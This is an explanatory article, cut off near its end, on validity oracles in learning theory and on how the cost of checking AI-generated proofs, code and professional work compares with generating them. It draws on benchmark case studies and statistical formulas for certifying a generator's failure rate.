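# Validity Oracles and Human Verification: The Cost of Checking Generated Outputs Compared with Sampling Them

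## What a validity oracle is and why checks are counted separately

In learning theory, a validity oracle determines whether an item, such as a sentence, image, computer program or mathematical proof, is valid, checking one item at a time. The oracle may be a person, a compiler, a test suite or a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof). Generative models have made such oracles important because the models produce items easily, while an expert may need hours or days to check one. Theorists therefore count oracle queries separately from training data and generated items. They study how few queries are needed to measure how often a finished model fails, to train a model that rarely fails, or to find one valid item.

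In October 2026, First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published. Under the rules in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each system had one attempt per problem, and the referees did not know which system had written which proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote its ten proofs for $36 in total. Thirty expert reviewers then met for two days to grade the work of all five systems, and First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of the ten problems correctly. Skimming the proofs would not have been enough to tell which were correct. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that referees in the project's previous round repeatedly found AI solutions that explained the routine steps in great detail but gave little attention to the hardest one.

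In the theory, GPT-6 Astra is a generator, a probability distribution q over possible texts. Each proof it writes is an output, or a draw from q. Proofs that mathematicians have written and published are examples, or draws from the true data distribution p. The validity function v assigns 1 to every valid item and 0 to every invalid one. The learner isn't given v and can only consult the validity oracle, here the reviewers. Asking the oracle about one item is a check, or validity query. A generator's invalidity is the probability that an output is invalid. Three of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs failed, which suggests an invalidity of around 30 percent on problems of this kind, though ten outputs are a small sample.

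The invalidity rate depends on what people decide v should check. The same reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so a stricter v that also required proper citation would put invalidity at 60 percent or more. In the previous round, referees chose from four grades and the organisers counted the top two as a pass, but some referees had to ask where the boundaries between grades were. The theory mostly treats v as a fixed yes-or-no rule.

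A generator that repeats one correct proof never produces anything invalid, so we also need a second measure, the loss, which measures how badly a generator covers the true data. The loss is the average, over examples x from p, of a penalty that shrinks as q gives x more probability. A common choice is the capped log-loss, min(M, log 1/q(x)), where the cap M keeps one missed example from making the loss infinite. Suppose the true data consist of two equally common proofs, A and B, and M = 10. A generator that always writes A has invalidity 0 and loss (0 + 10)/2 = 5. A generator that writes A a quarter of the time, B a quarter of the time and nonsense otherwise has invalidity one half, but its loss is lower, at log 4, or about 1.39.

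### Three activities, three prices

The word "sampling" can refer to collecting an example or to drawing an output, and people sometimes use it loosely for the whole business of drawing outputs and seeing whether they are right. These activities have different prices, so the bill has three terms:

total cost = (examples × price of an example) + (outputs × price of an output) + (checks × price of a check)

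In the First Proof case, another example cost almost nothing because the published literature already existed. An output from GPT-6 Astra cost about $3.60. Thirty reviewers spent two days checking at most fifty proofs, which is at least 1.2 expert-days per proof. At any realistic daily rate for a mathematician, checking a proof cost far more than the example and the output combined.

The three counts can also vary independently. A user can draw a thousand outputs and check ten of them, and one output may need several checks. Abouzaid and colleagues had 39 solutions to grade and sent each to at least two referees, which makes at least 78 checks. Theorists call the number of examples a procedure needs its sample complexity and the number of checks its query complexity. Adding the two can mislead. A procedure that needs 100,000 examples and 50 checks has a total of 100,050, while one that needs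 1,000 examples and 5,000 checks has a total of only 6,000. But if an example costs one cent and a check costs 200 dollars, the first procedure costs 11,000 dollars and the second just over a million.

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, model checks as queries because collecting samples is often cheap, whereas verifying validity may require a human in the loop. Mathematicians have since met this problem at scale. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, expects AI-generated proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can verify them unless the profession changes its policies and habits. He notes that the online database of Paul Erdős's problems already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions. A substantial number of these have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and in several cases the submitters have said they are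 unqualified to judge. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, accordingly aim to minimise the number of candidates an expert must read for each valid solution.

A machine oracle can make the third term much smaller. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. That left more than two hundred for human readers. Lean verifies only the proof of the formal statement, so even for the certified results a person must confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, nobody had done so.

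### Why valid examples can leave invalid outputs hidden

Even when examples are easy to collect, they cannot fully replace checks, because they show only valid items. Suppose two possible worlds differ only in that a certain unusual sentence is valid in the first and invalid in the second, and that the sentence never appears in the data in either world. The examples then have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner cannot determine from any number of them whether the sentence is valid. One check on the sentence would settle the matter. The sentence's absence from the data proves little either way, because a useful generator is supposed to produce valid items that nobody has written before.

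*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018), which introduced this learning problem, illustrates it with the trigram model. This kind of language model, widely used for decades, chooses each word using only the previous two. One trigram model, fitted to text from the *Wall Street Journal*, produced a sentence containing the words "two hundred four oh six three percent of the rates of interest stores". Short stretches of it look like financial news, but the whole is meaningless. This could happen because the fitting procedure rewarded the model for giving probability to real sentences but used no information about which other sentences were nonsense.

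The other example uses LaTeX, the typesetting language in which mathematicians write formulas. Every opening brace needs a closing one, so `{2+{x-y}` is invalid. The LaTeX compiler can serve as an exact validity oracle that takes little compute, since it rejects the broken formula at once. A model that picks each character from the previous n characters may never close a brace that lies more than n characters back, because the model has no record of that brace. A model of the same kind can stay valid by closing every brace within n characters and never putting one pair inside another. But real formulas contain nested braces, and this model gives such formulas probability zero, so its validity comes with a higher loss.

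In both examples, no member of the family can reproduce the true distribution exactly, which statisticians call model error. The learner has to choose which kind of imperfection to accept, but the training examples provide information about only one kind. Rittler and Chaudhuri prove that when the family does contain the true distribution, enough training examples can make checks unnecessary under suitable conditions. Hanneke and colleagues also note that a learner can be perfectly valid by returning its training examples, but they dismiss this as overfitting.

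All of this assumes that the examples themselves are valid. If the data contain errors, someone must first remove the invalid items, and that takes checks too. Rittler and Chaudhuri show that when a constant fraction of the raw items is valid, the total number of checks is of the order of the number of examples or the number of checks used in learning, whichever is larger. Most results therefore count only the checks used in learning, so anyone who must also clean the data by hand can expect to need more checks than the theorems state.

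### The two-part goal

A learner searches within a model class Q, for instance all trigram models or all neural networks of a certain design. The theory assumes that at least one member of Q never produces an invalid output, and it takes the member with the lowest loss among these as the benchmark. The learner must return a generator q̂ that satisfies two conditions:

Loss(q̂) ≤ Loss(best fully valid model in Q) + ε1

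Invalidity(q̂) ≤ ε2

With ε1 = 0.1 and ε2 = 0.01, for example, the loss may exceed the benchmark's by at most 0.1, and at most one output in a hundred may be invalid. The benchmark excludes models that achieve a low loss by producing invalid outputs, like the second generator in the example with proofs A and B. The tolerance ε2 is needed because finitely many checks on random outputs cannot establish that invalidity is exactly zero.

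The guarantee holds "with probability 1 − δ" because the learner relies on random draws, which may be unrepresentative. If δ = 0.05 and a hundred teams each train a generator on fresh data, on average at most five will get one that breaks a condition. This risk is separate from ε2, which concerns the outputs of a trained generator.

A proper learner must return a member of Q, while an improper learner may return any distribution. Suppose Q contains only trigram models. An improper learner could run one of them and replace any sentence that looks doubtful with a known valid one. The combination is not a trigram model, so a proper learner could not return it. Hanneke and colleagues show that proper learning can require exponentially many checks where improper learning needs only polynomially many.

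Some results also depend on how complicated the validity rule can be, which is usually measured by the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that a class of yes/no rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "a text is valid if it has at most t characters" can label a single text either way, depending on t. They can never reject a text of 10 characters and accept one of 20, so no pair of texts can be labelled in all four ways, and the VC dimension is 1. When the VC dimension is low, a few answers from the oracle greatly narrow down what the rule could be.

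### Where the query model comes from

The separation between examples and questions is older than modern generative modelling. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gives the learner two routines. EXAMPLES takes no input and returns a random item that satisfies the unknown rule. ORACLE takes an item the learner chooses and returns 1 if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. In a real system, Valiant wrote, the oracle "may be a human expert, a database of past observations", a deduction system or some mixture of these. The learner has to return a rule that never accepts an invalid item, though it may reject a small fraction of valid ones.

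Many accounts credit that paper with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which the learner sees both valid and invalid examples and may wrongly accept invalid ones or reject valid ones. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out that Valiant's model was different, and they characterise what is learnable under it. They also find that it suits generative models better than PAC learning does, because training data supply valid text and there is no standard distribution of invalid text.

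Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, catalogued the kinds of question a learner might ask. Her membership query is the same as a validity check, in that the learner submits an item and gets back one bit, yes or no. In her poker example, the unknown set consists of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. The learner submits a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a whole hypothesis and is told whether it is right, with a counterexample if it is wrong. Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer such questions correctly and proposed testing the hypothesis on random items instead. The same doubt applies to generators, since a mathematician who can tell whether a single proof is correct would struggle to say whether GPT-6 Astra produces only correct proofs.

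Angluin also saw a practical obstacle to membership queries. If the items are X-rays of possible tumours, a learning program may be unable to construct a realistic X-ray with the features the query requires. Current generators partly remove this obstacle because they produce complete items that an expert can look at.

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which items a person should label, because unlabelled items are much easier to get than labels. Rittler and Chaudhuri cite this as a parallel to their own aim of keeping checks few. But an active learner typically asks about items from the data, whose labels it does not know. In the validity problem, every example is assumed valid, so checking one would reveal nothing new, and the checks are used on outputs instead. Active learning also typically tries to learn from fewer labels what random labelled data could have taught, as Hanneke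 and colleagues noted in 2018. A check on a generator's output, by contrast, can supply information that no number of valid examples contains.

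## What a check costs compared with a generated output

Someone who has drawn an output and doesn't know whether it is valid can pay for a check or draw another output. The cost ratio compares the two prices:

cost ratio = cost of one check / cost of producing and scoring one output

If the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of an output is 100, one check costs as much as generating a hundred more outputs. At a ratio of 0.01, checking every output adds one percent to the bill. Ratios for real jobs range from about 0.001 to several hundred, so a policy that suits one job can be badly wrong for another.

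### Measuring the ratio

For a human checker, the top half of the fraction is:

cost of one check = (hours per check × hourly cost of a checker × number of checkers) + cost of delay

The hours should come from records of actual reviews where possible, and the hourly cost should include overheads as well as pay. The number of checkers matters because one person's check often doesn't spare the next person the work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that an author works out the structure of an argument once, but everyone who wants to verify the paper has to reconstruct it from the prose. Delay should also be counted, because a finished item that waits a week for a reviewer may lose value even if the review takes only an hour. The denominator should cover everything it takes to get one output, including failed runs and automatic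 scoring.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for most of these quantities from an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, whose outputs include spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks in the public set, which cost $361 at median wages. Monitoring software showed that they took an average of 109 minutes to assess work on a task they had not graded before, which cost $86. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, was 474 times cheaper than the human expert, so one output cost about 76 cents. A check therefore cost about 113 times as much as an output. If the client also had to wait two days for a reviewer, at $50 for each day of delay, a check would cost $186, or about 245 times as much as an output.

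Suppose a firm has a hundred such tasks. Experts working alone would cost $36,100. GPT-5 can draft all hundred for $76, and experts can review every draft for $8,600. In GDPval, experts preferred GPT-5's work to a human professional's 39 percent of the time, so the firm keeps 39 drafts and pays experts $22,021 to redo the other 61. The total is $30,697, and experts alone would cost 1.18 times as much. Free drafts would save the firm only another $76, while halving the review time would save $4,300.

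Let M be the price of an output, R the cost of reviewing it, H the cost of doing the task by hand and w the share of outputs that pass. The expected cost per task is M + R + (1 − w)H, so using the model saves money only when w is greater than (M + R)/H. Here that threshold is 24 percent. GPT-4o, an older model, won only 12.5 percent of its comparisons, so using it with review cost more than leaving the work to the experts. The best models now win or tie about 74 percent of the time. At the same prices, and counting ties as passes, using one with review would cost about half as much as using experts alone. Even a model that never failed would cut the cost only by a factor of 4.2, because every task would still need an $86 review.

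The firm could also skip the reviews. Other experts rated about 29 percent of a sample of GPT-5's losing work bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. At that rate, around 18 of the firm's 61 losing drafts would be unfit for use, and about two of those would be harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers caught both, those two drafts alone would justify the $8,600, provided each mistake would have cost more than $4,300. The total bill also depends heavily on what counts as valid. A firm that redid only the 18 unfit drafts would spend about $15,200, half as much as one that insisted on beating a human expert.

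These figures are rough. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude the cost of catastrophic mistakes from their own calculation, and they note that median wages probably understate what people this experienced charge. But reviewers may get faster as they become familiar with a task, which would lower the ratio.

### From milliseconds to days

Automatic checks cost the least. Companies use language models to turn a written problem, such as how to deliver goods at the lowest cost, into an optimisation model that a solver program can work on. The optimisation model may run without errors and still describe the wrong problem. Li and Hai (2026) test for this in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* by changing the numbers and solving again. For instance, a larger budget should never make the best plan worse. In one of their illustrations, raising the budget from 200 to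 401 worsens the result from 3,540 to 3,890, which proves that the optimisation model contains a fault. A full set of tests takes about 25 runs of the solver and 0.014 seconds on one processor core. Li and Hai put this three orders of magnitude below the cost of generating the optimisation model with a small language model, a cost ratio of about 0.001.

But these tests are only partial validity oracles, because they can prove a model wrong but cannot prove it right. They flagged none of 326 correct models. Under conditions of real use, they caught only 29 percent of the errors that Li and Hai planted, and they missed every case in which the model lacked a constraint altogether. Flags can also create work for people. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 of the 562 generated models that gave the right numerical answer. Li and Hai reviewed all 155, with a language model making a first pass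 and people auditing the doubtful cases. They traced 77 percent to an earlier step that had misread the problem text. A milder version of the tests cut the 155 flags to 13, but it also caught fewer of the wrong models.

When a machine can check the output exactly, generation can become the main expense. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 open problems from the Erdős database and required answers in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent). If it used the full budget on every problem, each solution cost about $10,000 to generate. No mathematician had to read the 66 failures, because an answer that Lean rejects does not count.

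Without such a checker, people have to read the outputs. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark each step of 200 AI-written answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. The marking took more than 500 hours, including repeated rounds of review, or an average of more than 2.5 hours per answer. One of the models took at most 15 minutes to write an answer. In First Proof, an output cost $3.60 to generate and took 1.2 days to check, so at an assumed $800 a day for a mathematician, checking cost about 270 times as much as generating.

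The number of checks per success matters as well as the effort each check takes. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running a research agent based on Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open in the Erdős database. An AI verifier screened the answers, and mathematicians then graded the ones that passed.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
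| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Candidate answers after AI screening | 212 |
| Answers that graders could classify | 200 |
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions by the AI | 5 |

The team had to assess about 16 candidates for each meaningful answer and 42 for each new one. They reduced the work by grading in stages and sent only 27 answers on to experts. Graders had to check each answer's interpretation of the problem as well as its proof, because 50 of the 63 technically correct answers addressed a version Erdős had not intended and had to be rejected.

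Graders also had to find out whether a result was new. For eight of the 13 meaningful answers, a solution already existed in the literature. Feng and colleagues reclassified one of these as a rediscovery only after first posting the paper, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) now counts four new solutions from the study. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since the 13 include answers already in the literature and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The counts also don't show how many correct answers the AI screening rejected. The First Proof results suggest that stronger models now fail less often, which reduces the number of checks per success but doesn't shorten each check.

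### Review loads in working organisations

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

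The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment as before, but still wrote only about three careful reviews, with comments, a month.

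It is less clear that this did harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that such measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on tool budgets, and developers chose when to adopt the tools.

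The data also give a rough price for an output. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request. If a reviewer costs $80 an hour, $19 buys about 14 minutes of review, so a quick approval cost less than the code and an hour's careful review cost about four times as much. Spending per pull request had risen more than tenfold in nine months, so outputs do not always get cheaper over time. AI-written pull requests also took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

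*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code repositories from 224 AI organisations. Among pull requests with no sign of AI use, about 80 percent were reviewed by someone other than the pull request's author, and that rate held steady over the study period. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people rather than a general habit of reviewing AI code less.

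Among scientists who said that AI saved them time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI outputs, according to a 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). The figure leaves out scientists who reported no time saving, some of whom may have used up everything they gained on checking.

### Is checking easier than producing?

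Many people expect checking work to be easier than producing it, and computer science seems to support this. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. Problems of this kind belong to a class called NP, in which every solution comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

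John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that NP problems do not show that checking is easier than generating in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than generating. For example, it is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a single word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem, since a programmer may write a feature in an afternoon and nobody may ever establish that it has no security holes.

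Neither argument settles whether a typical proof or report is easier to check than to produce. P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some hard problems have solutions that are easy to check, and Turing's theorem applies only to a check that must work on every program. A producer can often avoid Turing's limit by choosing a simple program or supplying a proof that it stops.

Pandit and colleagues had three AI models mark their own answers and calculated two rates for each problem. The solve rate was the share of steps in the answer that human experts judged correct. The verification rate was the share of steps on which the model's marking agreed with the experts'. For all three models, the verification rate was higher on almost every problem, and Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving.

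This result is weaker than it seems. Suppose six of an answer's ten steps are correct, for a solve rate of 60 percent. A model that marks every step as correct without reading any of them agrees with the experts on those six, so its verification rate is also 60 percent. If it catches just one of the four errors and raises no false alarms, its verification rate rises to 70 percent, above the solve rate. The comparison therefore shows that the models flagged more wrong steps than correct ones, but not that checking a whole answer takes less skill or effort than writing a correct one. In the same experiments, weak models marked nearly every step as correct, and better checkers also tended to be better at solving hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require a certain level of solving ability.

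The evidence is mixed on whether checking takes people less time than producing. In GDPval, experts took about 27 percent as long to review a piece of work as to do the task. In Hard2Verify, marking took at least 2.5 hours per answer, whereas contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one of the competitions that supplied the problems, have an average of an hour and a half per problem. The gap is partly because the marking covered every step and went through several rounds of review, and partly because contestants often fail to solve the problem. However, the markers also had the official solutions, which should have made their work faster. The time needed seems to depend as much on how thorough the check has to be as on whether the task is checking or producing.

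The dispute matters less for budgeting than it first appears, because both sides compare the effort of checking with the effort of solving, while the cost ratio compares the cost of a check with the price of a generated output. Checking can be easier for a person than doing the work and still be by far the largest part of the total cost. In GDPval, reviewers needed about a quarter of the time it would have taken to do the work, but a review still cost 113 times as much as GPT-5's output.

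Better generators may also make checks harder. In Hard2Verify, the AI checkers found errors most easily in answers by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models at solving the problems, and least easily in answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that pattern holds for people, they will take longer to find the errors that remain in a strong model's work.

### What happens as outputs get cheaper

If the price of a GDPval output fell tenfold, from 76 cents to about 8 cents, while a review still cost $86, the price of a reviewed output would fall by less than one percent. Most of the benefit would go to people who skipped the review. The ratio of review cost to output cost would rise from about 113 to more than 1,100.

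Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this pattern. In their account, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. They argue that AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check those outputs in seconds. As automation costs fall, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm may still find it profitable to use the unverified outputs if it keeps the gains while other people bear part of the risk.

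The theory depends on the second curve, the cost of checking, staying high. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press summary of the work, describes the time a human needs to check as "fixed by biology". The theory itself allows for some improvement, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in better monitoring tools and training to help verification keep up. They doubt that AI can simply take over the checking, because the checking model may miss the same errors as the model that produced the work. They also expect human expertise to shrink, because people learn to judge work by first doing the routine tasks that AI now takes over. Checking costs have already fallen substantially where an exact automatic test exists, as in Lean, so the theory applies best to work that only a person can judge.

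In this account, the supply of human checking limits how much output anyone can rely on, however much machines produce. Achim argues that in science the amount of verified knowledge may even fall. He starts from a point similar to Ma's, that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to work as a rough filter, because bad papers also took a long time to write and so reviewers had fewer of them to read.

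In Achim's model, researchers know how good their work is, but the journal editor doesn't. The editor sees only a paper's scope (how broad and ambitious it is) and uses it to decide how deeply referees should examine the paper. Broad papers are harder to produce, especially for weaker researchers. Referees are volunteers who give more time when they expect their reviews to establish more of scientific value. Achim notes that real reviewers name a manuscript's expected contribution among their main reasons for accepting an invitation.

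An invented example shows how making papers easier to write can add to referees' work. Suppose a thorough review is worth 12 points of effort to any author, and an ambitious paper takes a strong researcher 5 points and a weak one 15. Only the strong researcher will write one. AI then cuts the effort by two thirds for both. The weak researcher now needs only 5 points, which is less than the review is worth, and starts submitting ambitious papers too. If effort grows in proportion to scope, the editor can deter the weak researcher again by requiring papers three times as broad, which brings the weak researcher's effort back to 15. But referees then have three times as much material to check in every paper.

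As production gets easier, keeping the two groups apart eventually takes more referee time than the editor has. The editor then has to treat them more alike, so referees spend more of their time on weaker work. Each hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge, and some referees respond by reviewing for fewer hours, which reduces verified knowledge further. Achim proves that beyond a certain point neither verified knowledge nor referee time can increase, even if the editor uses the best available policy. Both strictly fall if the need to deter imitation still constrains the editor.

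The result depends on the editor being unable to see quality directly. If the editor could see it, cheaper production would leave verified knowledge the same or increase it. More informative early screening and faster checking also help. In a version of the model with two types of researcher, submission fees that vary with a paper's scope can remove the problem once production is cheap enough. The savings from cheaper research could outweigh the loss of verified knowledge, so Achim does not claim that society must end up worse off.

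Some evidence suggests that the old signals are weakening. Achim cites research by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that more sophisticated writing was associated with a better chance of publication for manuscripts written without language models, but a worse chance for those written with their help. They also estimate that scientists produced between 24 and 89 percent more manuscripts after adopting language models, depending on their field and background.

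Submissions are growing fast. Achim collects publishers' figures showing that article submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20 percent in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature rose by more than 30 percent, to 3.1 million. The preprint server arXiv received 284,486 papers in 2025, 14.3 percent more than the year before. Scientific publishing grew by an estimated 4 to 6 percent a year over much of the twentieth century.

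The evidence on reviewers fits the theory less well. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015, well before ChatGPT. In a major submission system, the share of invitations accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024, so an editor who once needed to ask two or three people to get one acceptance now has to ask four or five. But the number of invitations more than doubled during the eight years the data cover. If most of that growth came between 2018 and 2024, reviewers accepted about as many invitations in 2024 as in 2018. That looks more like a steady supply of reviewing falling behind demand than like the withdrawal of referees that Achim's model makes possible.

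## How many checks it takes to certify a finished generator

Reviewers are scarce, so anyone certifying a generator will want to use as few checks as possible. The simplest case is a finished generator that will not change. A tester draws outputs at random, has each one checked, and tries to show that the generator's invalidity is at most ε2. The arithmetic assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

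### The zero-failure test

Suppose a generator's invalidity is exactly ε2. Each random output is then valid with probability 1 − ε2, and n independent outputs are all valid with probability (1 − ε2)^n. A worse generator is even less likely to produce n valid outputs in a row. The tester decides on an acceptable risk δ of passing a bad generator and chooses n so that

(1 − ε2)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε2), which is roughly ln(1/δ) / ε2

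The generator passes if all n outputs are valid. With δ = 5 percent, the tester needs 299 checks for ε2 = 1 percent and 2,995 for ε2 = 0.1 percent. At ten minutes a check, that is about 50 and 500 hours of work, respectively. For proofs like those in First Proof, at 1.2 expert-days each, even the 1 percent certificate would take about 359 expert-days.

A tester who has seen n valid outputs and no invalid ones can put invalidity below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, since ln(1/0.05) is about 3. For a 1 percent limit on invalidity, raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent increases the number of checks from 299 to 459, while making the limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many. At 95 percent confidence, a generator that exceeds the limit has at most a one in twenty chance of passing. The confidence level is not the probability that a generator that passed is good, which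 would be zero if the tester examined only bad generators.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson's 1934 work. In a recent example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) uses language models to turn written requirements into SysML v2, a language engineers use to describe designs. All 604 test cases eventually reached a version with no conformance errors, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

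Hanneke and colleagues use the same test in designing learning algorithms. They note that a learner can verify a candidate generator with on the order of log(1/δ)/ε₂ checks for its invalidity and log(1/δ)/ε₁² examples for its loss. Their algorithms therefore need to succeed only, say, three times in four. Three independent runs all fail with probability 1/64, and the learner can use the test to find which run, if any, has worked.

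Sampling alone is impractical for certifying very low failure rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion failure-free runs. Proof can reduce this number. If a formal argument covers all but a thousandth of the cases a program will meet, the failure rate in the remaining cases only has to be below one in a million. Certifying that would take about three million failure-free runs drawn from those cases.

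Showing that a generator has improved also takes more checks than showing that it meets a limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result, one with no harmful outputs, should shift the odds between a given rate of harmful outputs and half that rate. It takes 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold from 1 percent toward 0.5 percent. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. But a clean result on all 520 multiplies the odds of a 0.1 percent rate, compared with 0.05 percent, by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate.

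### Allowing failures and stopping early

The zero-failure test rejects many good generators. One with an invalidity of 0.1 percent, ten times better than a 1 percent limit, still produces at least one invalid output in 299 about a quarter of the time. A tester can allow one failure but must then choose n so that a generator at the limit would rarely have so few:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

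The smallest n that works is 473. The table gives the numbers for a 1 percent limit at 95 percent confidence.

| Failures allowed | Checks | Hours at ten minutes each | Chance that a generator with 0.1% invalidity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 50 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 79 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 105 | 97% |

*CORE-RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a looser standard, a 5 percent failure rate at 90 percent confidence. Passing the test requires 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

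The tester has to choose the row in advance. If a tester plans 299 checks but extends the test to 473 after finding one invalid output, a generator at the 1 percent limit has two chances to pass, and the risk of passing it rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent. Stopping early to reject a generator is always safe. In a zero-failure test, a generator fails at its first invalid output, so one with 30 percent invalidity fails after about three checks on average.

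A tester who wants to be able to stop at any time can keep a running score, an idea that dates back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. The score starts at 1. Each valid output multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, the chance of a valid output at 0.1 percent invalidity divided by the chance at 1 percent. Each invalid output divides the score by 10. The tester certifies the generator if the score reaches 20. If invalidity is 1 percent or more, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. If every output is valid, the generator passes after 332 checks, 33 more than in the fixed test. If one is invalid, it passes after 587.

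Estimating invalidity is a different task from showing that it is low. If the true invalidity is p, the average of n checks has variance p(1 − p)/n, so a 95 percent interval of ±ε needs about 3.84 × p(1 − p)/ε² checks. Halving the margin quadruples the number of checks. GPT-6 Astra failed on three of ten First Proof problems, and the exact 95 percent interval around that 30 percent runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 323 proofs, or almost 390 expert-days. The learner also has to estimate the loss, which is an average, so Hanneke and colleagues need 1/ε1² examples for it but only 1/ε2 checks for invalidity.

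Testing several generators raises the chance of certifying a bad one. If a laboratory gives 20 candidates the 299-check test and all of them are just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. To keep the overall risk at δ with k candidates, the tester allows each one a risk of δ/k, which takes about ln(k/δ)/ε2 checks per candidate. The number per candidate grows slowly, from 597 for 20 candidates to 986 for 1,000, but testing 20 candidates already takes 11,940 checks in total.

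### Stretching human checks with a proxy score

A proxy score, such as the verdict of an AI judge (a model that grades another model's outputs), costs far less than a human check. Relying on it alone is risky. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) found that a single judge's approval rate overstated accuracy by up to 27 percentage points. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed correcting a large number of proxy scores with a small number of human ones. To estimate invalidity, the tester takes four steps:

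1. Score N random outputs with the proxy and take the average.
2. Pay people to check n other random outputs, and score those with the proxy too.
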